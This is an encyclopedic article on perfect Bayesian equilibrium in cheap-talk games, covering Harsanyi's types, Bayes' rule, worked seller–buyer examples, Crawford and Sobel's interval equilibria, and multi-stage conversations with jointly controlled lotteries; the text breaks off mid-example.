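# Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in games of communication with private information

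## Background: private information, messages and beliefs

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. A solution concept is a rule for predicting how people will play a game by selecting the ways of playing from which nobody has a reason to depart. PBE is the standard one for games in which players move in sequence and some know things that others do not. In a PBE, each player acts optimally given their beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the other players' strategies by Bayes' rule, the ordinary rule for learning from evidence, wherever that rule gives an answer.

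Giving advice is about the simplest situation of this kind. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) opens with a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective and gains from selling it either way, so the customer has to work out whether a recommendation to buy is informative. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) mentions brokers who advise investors and think tanks that advise lawmakers. In these games, the sender knows the relevant fact, called the state, and sends a message to the receiver, who then makes a decision. When messages are costless and non-binding, and the receiver cannot check them, game theorists call the communication cheap talk.

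What the customer should conclude from "this one is sound" depends on what the shopkeeper would have said about a defective product, which in turn depends on how customers react to such claims. PBE handles this circularity by describing both people's behaviour and the customer's beliefs together, then checking that each is consistent with the others.

### Nature draws the state

For a long time, game theorists had no workable way to formally describe situations in which players have private information. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, complained that the theory dealt almost entirely with games of complete information, in which everybody knows what each player can do and what each outcome is worth to each player. In real economic, political and military conflicts, participants often don't know all of this.

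Harsanyi, an economist at Berkeley, blamed the slow progress on an infinite regress. Suppose two factory owners compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first owner's best price depends on what she believes about her rival's costs. It also depends on what she believes he believes about her costs, on what she believes he believes she believes about his, and so on without end. Mathematically, each belief above the first level is a probability distribution over the distributions at the level below. With n players, each needs n − 1 beliefs at the first level and (n − 1)² at the second.

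Harsanyi dealt with this regress by adding a move at the start of the game. Before anyone acts, nature holds a lottery that determines everything the players are unsure about: each owner's costs and finances, and how much each owner has found out about the other. Each owner sees only his or her own part of the result, but both know the odds of the lottery. Harsanyi called these odds the basic probability distribution; most later writers call them the common prior. An owner who knows the odds and his or her own draw can calculate what to believe about the other's draw, about the other's beliefs, and so on to whatever level is needed. Harsanyi called the possible draws a player's "types". He also gave a second interpretation of the same mathematics, in which each player is drawn at random from a large population of mixed types.

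Adding nature's lottery to the game turns incomplete information into imperfect information. Information is incomplete when players do not know the rules, and imperfect when they know the rules but have not seen some earlier move. With the lottery included, every player knows the rules but has not seen part of nature's move. Game theorists already knew how to handle unseen moves. The device also works for uncertainty about things other than costs. If a player is unsure whether a rival has some option, the modeler gives the rival that option in every case and, in the cases where the rival is supposed to lack it, attaches a payoff so bad that the rival would never take it.

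In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* (1968), Harsanyi showed that every Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game yields an equilibrium of the original one, which he called a Bayesian equilibrium point. The substitution assumes that a single lottery could have produced everyone's private probabilities. In *Part III* (1968), Harsanyi called games that satisfy this assumption consistent and showed that the lottery in such a game is essentially unique. He called games with no such lottery inconsistent. The assumption is mild with one sender and one receiver. The sender knows the state, so only the receiver's probabilities affect anyone's choice, and the sender just has to know what they are.

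### Strategies, information sets and Nash equilibrium

*Equilibrium Refinements* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a sequential game as a tree. Each branching point belongs to one player (or to nature), each branch is a possible action, and each endpoint gives a payoff for every player. An information set is a group of branching points that the player to move cannot tell apart. The same actions must be available at all of them, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by the actions on offer. A customer who has just heard "this one is sound" is at an information set with two branching points, one where the product is good and one where it is bad, and has to make a single choice for both.

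A strategy is a complete plan that specifies an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every information set at which the player might have to move. This includes information sets that are never reached when the players follow their strategies, which cause most of the difficulties in this subject.

John Nash's concept, published in 1951, is the starting point for all the others. Write σ₁ and σ₂ for the strategies of two players and u₁ and u₂ for their expected payoffs. The pair (σ₁, σ₂) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by changing strategy alone:

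u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ u₁(σ₁′, σ₂) for every alternative σ₁′, and u₂(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ u₂(σ₁, σ₂′) for every alternative σ₂′.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff, as calculated before play begins, by switching to a different complete plan while the others keep theirs. An instruction for a situation that never arises does not affect anyone's expected payoff, so a Nash equilibrium can contain absurd instructions as long as they are never used.

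### An empty threat that survives

A small game illustrates the problem. Player 1 owns a firm and can stay out of a market or enter it in one of two ways, A or B. Player 2 already runs a business there. If player 1 enters, she sees the entry but not whether it was A or B, and she can fight or accommodate. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| Player 1's move | Player 2 fights | Player 2 accommodates |
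|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Enter by way A | −1, −1 | 3, 0 |
| Enter by way B | −1, −1 | 2, 1 |

If player 1 plans to stay out and player 2 plans to fight any entry, player 1 gets 0 and would get −1 by entering. Player 2 gets 2 whatever she plans, because player 1 doesn't enter. These plans are therefore a Nash equilibrium. But the equilibrium depends on a threat that player 2 would regret carrying out, because fighting gives her −1 and accommodating gives her at least 0.

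Reinhard Selten proposed subgame perfection in 1965 as a remedy for empty threats. A subgame is a part of the tree that begins at a single point, contains everything that follows, and does not split an information set. A pair of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. If player 2 could see how player 1 entered, subgame perfection would rule out her threat to fight. Each kind of entry would begin a subgame in which only she chooses, and she would do better by accommodating than by fighting, getting 0 instead of −1 after A and 1 instead of −1 after B.

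But she cannot see which entry was chosen. The two entries lead to positions in the same information set, and no subgame can begin at either one, so the only subgame is the whole game. Subgame perfection then requires only a Nash equilibrium, and "stay out, fight" is one. Wolitzky notes that games with private information have no proper subgames, so subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibria in the games discussed here.

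In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) returned to the parts of the game tree that play does not reach. He acknowledged in the abstract that his earlier definition of perfectness had not removed all the difficulties there, and that his earlier use of the word "perfect" was "premature".

Suppose that when player 2 notices an entry, she believes it was by way A with probability q and by way B with probability 1 − q. Fighting gives her −1, while accommodating gives her q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q, which is at least 0 for every q. Fighting is therefore not optimal under any belief, so requiring her action to be optimal for some belief rules out the threat to fight. Player 1 foresees that she will accommodate and enters by way A, which gives 3, more than the 2 or 0 from the other choices. Player 2's belief must match this strategy,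 so the game's only PBE has q = 1 and payoffs of 3 for player 1 and 0 for player 2.

### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

The entry game has a hidden move rather than a hidden state, but Harsanyi's device makes the two equivalent. Eric Rasmusen's lecture slides on *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* give a version in which the entrant is either strong or weak and only the entrant knows which. The incumbent never gains by fighting, yet "stay out if strong, stay out if weak, and fight any entry" is a Nash equilibrium, and subgame perfection cannot exclude it. Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, makes the point for sequential games with private information in general. Harsanyi's Bayesian equilibrium, like Nash equilibrium, allows bad choices at points that play never reaches. The solution is to specify beliefs explicitly. An assessment combines a list of strategies with a belief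 at every information set, and a perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a kind of assessment, not a list of strategies alone.

Where do the beliefs come from? Let μ(ω) be the prior, the receiver's probability for state ω before any message arrives. Let π(m | ω) be the probability with which the sender's strategy sends message m in state ω. After reading m, the receiver should hold the posterior

p(ω | m) = π(m | ω) μ(ω) / Σ_ω′ π(m | ω′) μ(ω′).

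The numerator is the probability that the state is ω and the message is m, and the denominator is the total probability of m, summed over every state ω′ in which it could be sent.

Suppose 40 per cent of products are good. A shopkeeper calls every good product and half of the bad ones "sound", and calls the rest "defective". A customer hears "sound" with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and should then believe the product is good with probability 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. A customer who hears "defective" should put that probability at 0. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by how often each message occurs, is 0.7 × (0.4 / 0.7) + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4, which equals the prior. Messages can spread out the receiver's beliefs, but this weighted average equals the prior whatever strategy the sender uses.

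Bayes' rule does not define a belief after an event that has probability zero. In Rasmusen's entry game, if both strong and weak entrants stay out, the probability of entry is zero. An incumbent who sees an entry anyway would have to divide zero by zero to calculate the probability that the entrant is strong. An information set is on path if play reaches it with positive probability under the equilibrium strategies, and off path otherwise, so Bayes' rule determines beliefs only on path. In the two entry games, the choice of off-path belief doesn't matter because fighting is a mistake under every belief, but in other games it determines the outcome.

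Some versions of PBE restrict off-path beliefs considerably, and Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium restricts them further. Battigalli finds that no version is universally accepted. Weak PBE, the most permissive version, leaves off-path beliefs unrestricted and is a sufficient working definition for a game with one sender, one message and one decision.

### The working definition for a sender and a receiver

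Play runs as follows. Nature draws a state ω from the prior μ and shows it to the sender. The sender picks a message m. The receiver reads it, forms a posterior and chooses an action a. The sender's payoff is then u_S(ω, a) and the receiver's is u_R(ω, a). The message appears in neither, which is what makes the talk cheap. Let s(a | m) be the probability that the receiver takes action a after message m. A sender's strategy π, a receiver's strategy s and a posterior for each message form a PBE when three conditions hold:

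- Messages are optimal. In every state ω, the sender uses only messages that make the expected payoff Σ_a s(a | m) u_S(ω, a) as large as any available message could make it.
- Actions are optimal given beliefs. After every message m, the receiver uses only actions that maximise Σ_ω p(ω | m) u_R(ω, a).
- Beliefs follow Bayes' rule on path. For every message that the sender uses with positive probability in some state, p(ω | m) is the posterior from the formula above.

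The sender's message must be optimal in each state separately. A sender who has learned that the product is bad chooses the message that is best now, regardless of any promise to be honest on average. The strategies are also simultaneous, in that the receiver's way of interpreting messages stays fixed when the sender considers a different message. If a shopkeeper lies once by calling a bad product "good", customers react as they would to an honest use of the word.

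The receiver may hold any belief after a message that the sender never uses, but must act optimally on that belief, and the sender must not gain by sending the message. Babichenko and colleagues simplify this by having the receiver treat each unused message exactly like some message in use. It is then enough to compare the messages in use. This does not rule out any equilibrium outcome, because a sender who does not gain by switching to a message in use will not gain by switching to a copy of it.

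### Babbling

Every game of this kind has at least one PBE in which messages carry no information, called a babbling equilibrium. The sender sends the same message in every state, or picks messages at random without looking at the state, so the posterior after each message equals the prior. The receiver then takes whatever action is best under the prior, regardless of the message. Since no message changes the action, the sender has no reason to prefer one message to another. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026), a study of cheap talk over many periods, notes that an equilibrium with uninformative messages always exists in that setting too.

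In any PBE, the receiver's expected payoff is at least as high as under babbling, because the receiver could ignore the message and take the action that is best under the prior. The sender, however, can be worse off in an equilibrium where messages carry information than in one where they carry none, if the receiver uses that information to take actions the sender dislikes.

Every cheap-talk game has a PBE, because babbling is always one. The open question in each game is whether it also has a better equilibrium.

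### A seller and a buyer

Geffner's shopkeeper story is a good test case once it has numbers. A product is good with probability 0.4 and bad with probability 0.6. The seller knows which it is and can tell the buyer anything. The buyer then decides whether to buy, and without a sale both get 0. The table gives the payoffs from a sale for two sellers. One earns 1 on any sale. The other earns 1 on selling a good product but loses 0.5 on selling a bad one, for example because complaints and a fine exceed the margin.

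| Product | Buyer | Seller who earns on any sale | Seller who loses on a bad sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (0.4) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad (0.6) | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

If the buyer's posterior probability that the product is good is q, buying has an expected value of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The buyer therefore buys if q is above 0.5, does not buy if q is below 0.5, and is indifferent at 0.5. At the prior of 0.4, the expected value is −0.2, so the buyer does not buy without advice.

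No PBE has a sale when the seller earns on any sale. Let r(m) be the probability that the buyer buys after message m. The seller's expected payoff from sending m is r(m), whether the product is good or bad, so the seller sends only messages for which r(m) is highest. Suppose that this highest value is above zero. The buyer then buys with some probability after every message in use, which is optimal only if q is at least 0.5 after each of them. But the posteriors must average to the prior of 0.4, which is impossible if they are all at least 0.5. So the highest value is zero, and the buyer never buys after any message, used or unused. The proof holds for any number of words, and even if the seller chooses messages at random or the buyer chooses at random whether to buy.

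Both the buyer and the seller lose from this failure. If the buyer could see the product, a good one would always sell, and each of them would expect 0.4. A seller with a good product wants to tell the truth, but the message can't persuade the buyer because a seller with a bad product would say the same thing. Messages remain worthless even when the buyer is less suspicious. If the share of good products is 0.6, the buyer buys every time, bad products included, based on the prior alone.

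When the seller loses 0.5 on a bad sale and the share of good products is again 0.4, honest advice is a PBE. The seller says "good" of a good product and "bad" of a bad one, and the buyer buys only after "good". By Bayes' rule, the buyer's posterior probability that the product is good is 1 after "good" and 0 after "bad". The buyer therefore does best to buy after "good", which yields 1 rather than 0, and to decline after "bad", which yields 0 rather than −1. With a good product, the seller gets 1 by saying "good" and 0 by saying "bad". With a bad product, the seller gets −0.5 by saying "good" and 0 by saying "bad", so the seller does best to be honest in both cases. If there are other words that the seller never uses, the buyer treats them like "bad". Both sides expect 0.4, as much as if the buyer could inspect the product. A loss of only 0.01 would support the same equilibrium.

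Babbling is still a PBE. If the seller tosses a coin to choose between "good" and "bad", regardless of the product's quality, the buyer's posterior stays at 0.4 after either word and the buyer declines. The seller gets 0 from both words in both states, so tossing the coin is optimal. Because the seller sends both words with positive probability, Bayes' rule determines every belief, and no stricter rule about off-path beliefs can eliminate this equilibrium.

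Only these two outcomes are possible. This seller wants the highest available chance of a purchase, r(m), when the product is good and the lowest when it is bad. If the highest and lowest differ, the seller uses separate messages for good and bad products, so the buyer learns the truth and the result is the same as with honest advice. (The seller may customarily say "bad" for a good product, but messages get their meaning from use, so the payoffs do not change.) If the highest and lowest are equal, all messages lead to the same chance of a purchase. That chance is zero, because at least one message in use must leave the posterior at 0.4 or less.

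Geffner proves a result for receivers with two actions, using sequential equilibrium and a rule that players break ties in each other's favour. If the receiver does strictly better by ignoring the sender's preferred recommendation than by always following it, some babbling equilibrium is at least as good for both players as every other equilibrium. Otherwise, following the recommendation is an equilibrium outcome, and both players do at least as well there as in any other equilibrium. For the seller who earns on any sale, following means always buying, which gives the buyer −0.2, compared with 0 from ignoring the recommendation. For the seller who loses on a bad sale, following means buying only good products, which gives the buyer 0.4.

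## 1982: how much free messages can convey

In the last example, the seller tells the buyer either everything or nothing, because the product is either good or bad and the buyer either buys it or doesn't. But a lot of advice is about an amount. For example, a president might have to decide how much to spend on a military conflict, with help from an adviser who knows how serious it is. They agree that a more serious conflict calls for more money, but the adviser would like to spend somewhat more than the president would.

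Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that cheap talk has different effects when interests coincide and when they are opposed. According to Wolitzky's *Cheap Talk* (2024), the wish to understand the cases in between led to Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the paper that most later work builds on. Crawford and Sobel showed that a sender with partly shared interests can convey some information, but only coarsely. The sender divides the range of possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the true state is in.

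### The model

The sender learns the state ω, a number between 0 and 1, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action a, also a number. Crawford and Sobel's general model makes three main assumptions. In every state, each player has a single best action, and their payoff falls as the action moves away from it in either direction. Both players want a higher action when the state is higher. The two players' best actions differ in every state, and the sender's is usually taken to be higher.

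Most applications use one special case, the uniform-quadratic example. Every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the payoffs are

u_R(ω, a) = −(a − ω)² and u_S(ω, a) = −(a − ω − b)².

The receiver wants the action to equal the state, and the sender wants it to equal the state plus b, a positive number called the bias that both players know. Losses grow with the square of the error, so being off by 0.2 is four times as bad as being off by 0.1. The receiver's best response to any message is the expected value of the state given that message.

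Unlike the seller who earns on any sale, this sender prefers different actions in different states. With b = 0.05, the sender wants an action of 0.15 when the state is 0.1, and would be much worse off with an action of 1. The seller wants a purchase whatever the state, which makes messages worthless when there is one product to buy or refuse. With two products, Wolitzky shows that the seller can still credibly say which one is better.

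### Why complete honesty fails

Suppose the sender always reports the exact state and the receiver believes every report. If b is 0.05 and the state is 0.3, an honest report leads to an action of 0.3, but the sender wants 0.35 and can get it by reporting 0.35. A lecture that MIT OpenCourseWare recorded in autumn 2025 gives the everyday example of an adviser who favours intervention but, instead of admitting it, says that this particular conflict is really serious.

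The receiver cannot correct for the sender's exaggeration by subtracting 0.05 from every report, because the sender would then add 0.10. No other code helps either, because if the receiver could work out the exact state from the message, the sender in state 0.3 would send the message for state 0.35.

This argument works only if there is a state slightly above the true one for the sender to imitate. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. In state 0, telling the truth leads to an action 3/16 below what the sender wants, while imitating state 1/4 leads to one only 1/16 too high, so the sender lies. But if the bias is 1/8 or less, the smallest possible lie overshoots by at least as much as the truth falls short, and complete honesty is a PBE. Similarly, the seller who loses on a bad sale can be honest because the only available lie goes too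 far. For any given bias, however, complete honesty is no longer a PBE once the possible states are close enough together.

### Why the number of intervals is finite

Let a and a′ be any two actions that the receiver takes in a PBE of the uniform-quadratic example, with a < a′. The sender prefers a in some states and a′ in others, so the sender is indifferent between them at some state t. The sender strictly prefers a below t and a′ above t, so the receiver takes a only when the state is at most t, and a′ only when it is at least t. This holds for every pair of actions, so the states that lead to any one action form an interval, and these intervals do not overlap.

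The argument also limits how close together the actions can be. The receiver's action is the expected state, so a is at most t. The sender is indifferent at t only if the ideal action, t + b, is exactly halfway between a and a′. So a is at least b below the halfway point, a′ is at least b above it, and the two actions are at least 2b apart. At most 1 + 1/(2b) actions can therefore fit between 0 and 1. For b = 0.05 this limit is 11, though the true maximum is three.

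*Credible Signaling in the “Letter of Recommendation” Game* (Utgoff 2005), a master's thesis that follows the 1982 proof closely, works through the general case. Any two equilibrium actions differ by at least the smallest disagreement, across all states, between the sender's and the receiver's preferred actions. If that smallest disagreement is greater than zero, the number of intervals is finite.

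The limit also depends on the state having a lowest and a highest value. *Truth and Deception* (2026) uses a version of the model in which the state can be any real number. The actions must still be a minimum distance apart, but their range is unbounded, and an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals.

### Where the cut-offs fall

Suppose there are N intervals, with cut-offs 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. After hearing that the state is in the interval from t_{i−1} to t_i, the receiver chooses the midpoint, a_i = (t_{i−1} + t_i)/2. At each cut-off between two intervals, the sender has to be indifferent between the action below and the action above, so the sender's ideal action must be halfway between them:

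t_i + b = (a_i + a_{i+1})/2.

Substituting the midpoints for a_i and a_{i+1} and rearranging gives

t_{i+1} − t_i = (t_i − t_{i−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by exactly 4b. If two neighbouring intervals had equal length, their midpoints would be equally far from the cut-off, and a sender at the cut-off, who wants an action slightly above the true state, would choose the higher one. To make that sender indifferent, the average of the two actions has to rise by b. With the lower action fixed, the higher one has to rise by 2b, and because it is the midpoint of its interval, the top of that interval has to rise by 4b. The higher message then covers so many states that the receiver's action is too high even for a biased sender at the cut-off.

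Indifference at the cut-offs is enough, so there is no need to check every state against every message. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026), which uses the same derivation, explains why. The receiver's actions rise from one interval to the next and the sender's losses are quadratic, so a sender who does not gain by moving to a neighbouring message does not gain by moving further away.

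The lengths of the intervals must add up to 1. If the first has length ℓ, the others have lengths ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and the total is Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b. Setting this equal to 1 gives

ℓ = (1 − 2N(N − 1)b) / N.

The first interval is the shortest, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists exactly when its length ℓ is positive, that is, when 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) states this condition as thresholds on the bias, which must be below 1/4 for two intervals, 1/12 for three, and 1/24 for four. If the bias is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, even though the sender and the receiver still agree that higher states call for higher actions.

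The largest possible number of intervals, N, is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a test of honesty in language models, uses this number as a benchmark. An adviser who distinguishes many more intervals reveals more than any equilibrium of this type allows. An adviser who distinguishes fewer may be playing a less informative equilibrium. The limit applies to a single message from sender to receiver, and longer conversations or a mediator can sometimes do better.

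### A bias of one-twentieth

Let b = 1/20, so that the sender always wants an action 0.05 higher than the receiver does. An equilibrium with N intervals requires 2N(N − 1)b to be below 1. It is 0.6 for N = 3 and 1.2 for N = 4, so at most three intervals are possible. With three, the first has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and each later interval is 0.2 longer than the one before. The lengths are therefore about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cut-offs at about 0.133 and 0.467. The sender can call the intervals "low", "middle" and "high", and the receiver responds with actions of about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733.

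States close to the first cut-off illustrate why the sender has no reason to misreport. In state 0.13, the sender's ideal action is 0.18. Saying "low" leads to an action about 0.113 away from that ideal, while saying "middle" leads to one 0.12 away, so the sender says "low". In state 0.14, the ideal action is 0.19. The action after "low" is about 0.123 away and the action after "middle" is 0.11 away, so the sender says "middle".

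If the state is in an interval of length ℓ, the receiver's average squared error is ℓ²/12. The state is in that interval with probability ℓ, so the interval adds ℓ³/12 to the expected loss. The total for three intervals is (0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³)/12, or about 0.0159. Babbling has a single interval of length 1, so the loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833. There is also an equilibrium with two intervals.

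| Equilibrium when b = 1/20 | Cut-offs | Receiver's actions | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | none | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Two intervals | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| Three intervals | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |

With three vague words, the receiver's loss is about 81 per cent lower than under babbling, and with two it is 72 per cent lower. Three equal intervals would reduce the loss further, to 0.0093, but the sender would not truthfully report which interval contains the state.

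Economists often call the equilibrium with the most intervals the finest or most informative. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, point out that "most informative" is misleading, because adding an interval usually moves the existing cut-offs. In the table, a receiver who hears "middle" in the three-interval equilibrium cannot tell whether the state is above or below 0.4, which the two-interval equilibrium would have revealed. The three-interval equilibrium is better for the receiver on average, but not in every state.

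### Who prefers the finest partition

Better information benefits the sender as well as the receiver. In each row of the table, the sender's expected loss exceeds the receiver's by b², which is 0.0025. The receiver always chooses the expected state given the message, so the average action equals the average state, 0.5, whatever the sender's strategy. The sender would prefer an average of 0.55, but no equilibrium provides it. Messages can change only how closely the action follows the state, and both players want it to follow closely. As Forges (2019) notes in *Games with incomplete information*, the players' expected payoffs differ only by a constant, so they rank the equilibria in the same order.

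Crawford and Sobel proved a more general version under an extra condition. It applies to any two sequences of cut-offs that run upwards from 0 and satisfy the indifference condition at each step. If one sequence has a higher first cut-off, all its later cut-offs must be higher too. The uniform-quadratic example satisfies this because t_i = i·t₁ + 2i(i − 1)b, which rises with t₁. When the extra condition holds, there is exactly one equilibrium partition for each possible number of intervals, and both players' expected payoffs, calculated before the sender learns the state, rise with that number.

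Crawford and Sobel also showed that, if the players always use the equilibrium with the most intervals, the receiver does better when the two players' preferences are closer. The formulas above give the size of this effect in the uniform-quadratic example.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Length of the first interval | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0608 |
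| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0308 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.0159 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.0033 |

When the bias falls from 0.2 to 0.1, there are still two intervals, but the receiver's loss falls by half because they become more equal. A receiver choosing between equally informed advisers should therefore prefer the less biased one, provided everybody expects the finest partition.

The sender prefers the finest partition before learning the state, but may not afterward. With b = 0.05, a sender who learns that the state is 0.45 wants an action of 0.5, which babbling produces, while the three-interval equilibrium gives 0.3. A sender in state 0 wants 0.05, and much prefers the three-interval equilibrium's 0.067 to 0.5. Chen and colleagues note that such a conflict always exists in Crawford and Sobel's model when there is more than one equilibrium outcome, since in some state the sender gets the ideal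 action under babbling. They conclude that a shared preference before the state is known is not a compelling reason to expect the finest partition, which is why theorists have looked for other criteria. Their objection is strong because the sender in this game already knows the state when choosing what to say.

### The gap in the existence proof

Crawford and Sobel's main theorem establishes that there is a largest possible number of intervals, and that an equilibrium exists for that number and for every smaller one. In the uniform-quadratic example this follows from the formula for ℓ, because if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1 for some N, it is also below 1 for every smaller N.

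The general model has no such formula. In Utgoff's presentation, the original proof starts by choosing a first cut-off t₁. The indifference condition then determines the second cut-off from the first, the third from the first two, and so on until no further cut-off fits below 1. The cut-offs form an equilibrium only if the last one is exactly 1. The proof therefore varies t₁ and counts how many steps fit. A first cut-off of 1 allows one step, some other choice allows the maximum, and the count changes by at most one at a time. Where it changes, the last cut-off is exactly 1, so there is an equilibrium with every number of steps from one to the maximum.

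In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, first circulated in August 2019, Kono and Kandori (2021) used a counter-example to show that some statements in the original proof are incorrect. They confirmed that the theorem is correct and supplied a correct proof. Wolitzky locates the error in the proof of the theorem's last part, the claim about every smaller number of intervals. The finite limit and the uniform-quadratic results do not depend on that step, so the correction does not change the calculations above.

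### Why unused messages do not matter

Crawford and Sobel used Bayesian Nash equilibrium, as Harsanyi's Bayesian equilibrium is now usually called, rather than PBE. Later writers, including Chen and colleagues, generally restate the results with PBE. Dean (2017), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, names weak PBE as the correct concept for this model.

The difference could have mattered because a receiver of messages can make empty threats, like the one that supports a Nash equilibrium in the previous section's entry game. For example, the receiver could plan to choose an action of 2 after any unexpected message. No belief could justify that choice, since the state is never above 1, but Nash equilibrium allows it as long as the sender never sends such a message.

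In cheap talk, however, the receiver never needs a threat of this kind. Given any Bayesian Nash equilibrium, we can have the receiver treat each unused word like some word in use, as Babichenko and colleagues do. Every response is then optimal given a belief, as PBE requires, and the sender still has no reason to deviate. Neither player's behaviour on path changes, so every outcome of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in this model is also the outcome of a PBE. The reverse is true because the strategies in a PBE always form a Nash equilibrium.

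An equilibrium limits how the receiver can respond to unused words. If the sender says "low" in every state, the receiver might respond to "low" with 0.5 and to the unused word "perhaps" with 1/3. A sender in state 0 will then say "perhaps", so babbling is no longer an equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues extend the argument by having the sender choose at random between "low", "perhaps" and every other spare word whenever the sender would have said "low". The outcome is the same, but every word is now on path, so Bayes' rule determines every belief. The standard rules about off-path beliefs, including those economists designed for games with costly messages, then have nothing to restrict. The earlier example, in which the seller tossed a coin between "good" and "bad", is a special case of this.

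The argument depends on messages being free. If the receiver responds to an unused message as they would to a used one, the sender loses the reason to deviate only if both messages cost the sender the same. The MIT lecture compares cheap talk with a job market in which workers go to college to show employers that they are able. Suppose every worker goes to college and earns the same wage, and employers treat anyone who skips college like a graduate. Workers would then skip college, because they would get the same wage without the cost.

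In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) distinguish this harmless freedom in off-path behaviour from two other sources of multiple equilibria. One is that words are arbitrary. People in Paris and Warsaw use different words for a white house, but this doesn't matter as long as listeners in each city know which houses the word describes. The other, which they regard as the fundamental problem, is that different equilibria can link states to actions in different ways. With a bias of 1/20, babbling, two intervals and three intervals are all PBE outcomes, and the standard restrictions on off-path beliefs eliminate none of them. A criterion that Joseph Farrell proposed in 1993 can eliminate outcomes, because it assumes that unused messages always exist and that the receiver must read some of them in specific ways. But as Chen and colleagues note, when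 the uniform-quadratic example has several equilibrium outcomes, none of them satisfies the criterion, so it rules out all three.

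## 1986 to 2026: longer conversations and mediators

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender speaks once and the receiver only listens. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, state that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when one side is strictly better informed and the other has no private information to add. Forges traces the idea to reports that Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns wrote for the US Disarmament Agency in the 1960s, which included games with equilibrium payoffs that the players can reach only if the informed side reveals its information in two stages.

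The receiver has no facts to contribute to such a conversation, but can contribute randomness.

### A lottery that neither player controls

Suppose the sender and the receiver want to toss a fair coin in the middle of a conversation, and neither trusts the other to toss it. Each privately picks 1 or 2, and they announce their picks at the same moment. If the picks match, the result is heads, and otherwise it is tails. If either player picks each number with probability one half, the chance of a match is one half whatever the other does, so neither can shift the odds alone. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery.

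Other odds need more numbers. For a chance of 4/9, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 8, and they take the remainder when the sum is divided by 9. If either player picks uniformly at random, all nine remainders are equally likely, so the players can agree that 0, 1, 2 and 3 mean heads. They have to announce their picks simultaneously, because otherwise whoever spoke second could choose the result. The sender also has to pick without regard to the state, so that the lottery doesn't change the receiver's beliefs.

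In the conversations below, the lottery determines whether the sender reveals more. If the result is "stop", any further talk is babbling. If it is "continue", the players play an equilibrium in which the next message is informative. Both are equilibria of the rest of the game, so both players are willing to abide by the result. The receiver couldn't toss a coin alone, because a receiver who would rather hear more would always report "continue".

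### A conversation with a bias of one-tenth

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, added a second stage of talk to the Crawford–Sobel model. In the uniform-quadratic example with a bias of 1/10, a single message allows at most two intervals, with a cut-off at 0.3 and an expected loss of 0.0308 for the receiver. Three intervals with cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.4 would reduce the loss to 0.0193, but they are not an equilibrium. The receiver would respond with actions of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and a sender in a state just below 0.2, who wants an action of almost 0.3, would say "middle" instead of "low".

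The lottery makes that lie risky. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, sketch Krishna and Morgan's construction, which for this bias gives the following conversation:

1. The sender says whether the state is below or above 0.2, and at the same time both players pick their numbers for the lottery.
2. If the sender said "below", the receiver chooses 0.1.
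3. If the sender said "above", the lottery stops the conversation with probability 4/9, and the receiver chooses 0.6, the midpoint of everything above 0.2.
4. With probability 5/9 the conversation continues. The sender says whether the state is below or above 0.4, and the receiver chooses 0.3 or 0.7.

A sender in state 0.2 wants 0.3. Saying "below" leads to an action 0.2 away, for a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" leads to 0.3 if the conversation continues and 0.6 if it stops, for an expected loss of 4/9 × 0.09, also 0.04. The sender is therefore indifferent in this state, and strictly prefers "below" in lower states and "above" in higher ones. In state 0.4, the second cut-off, the sender wants 0.5 and is indifferent between 0.3 and 0.7 because they are equally far away.

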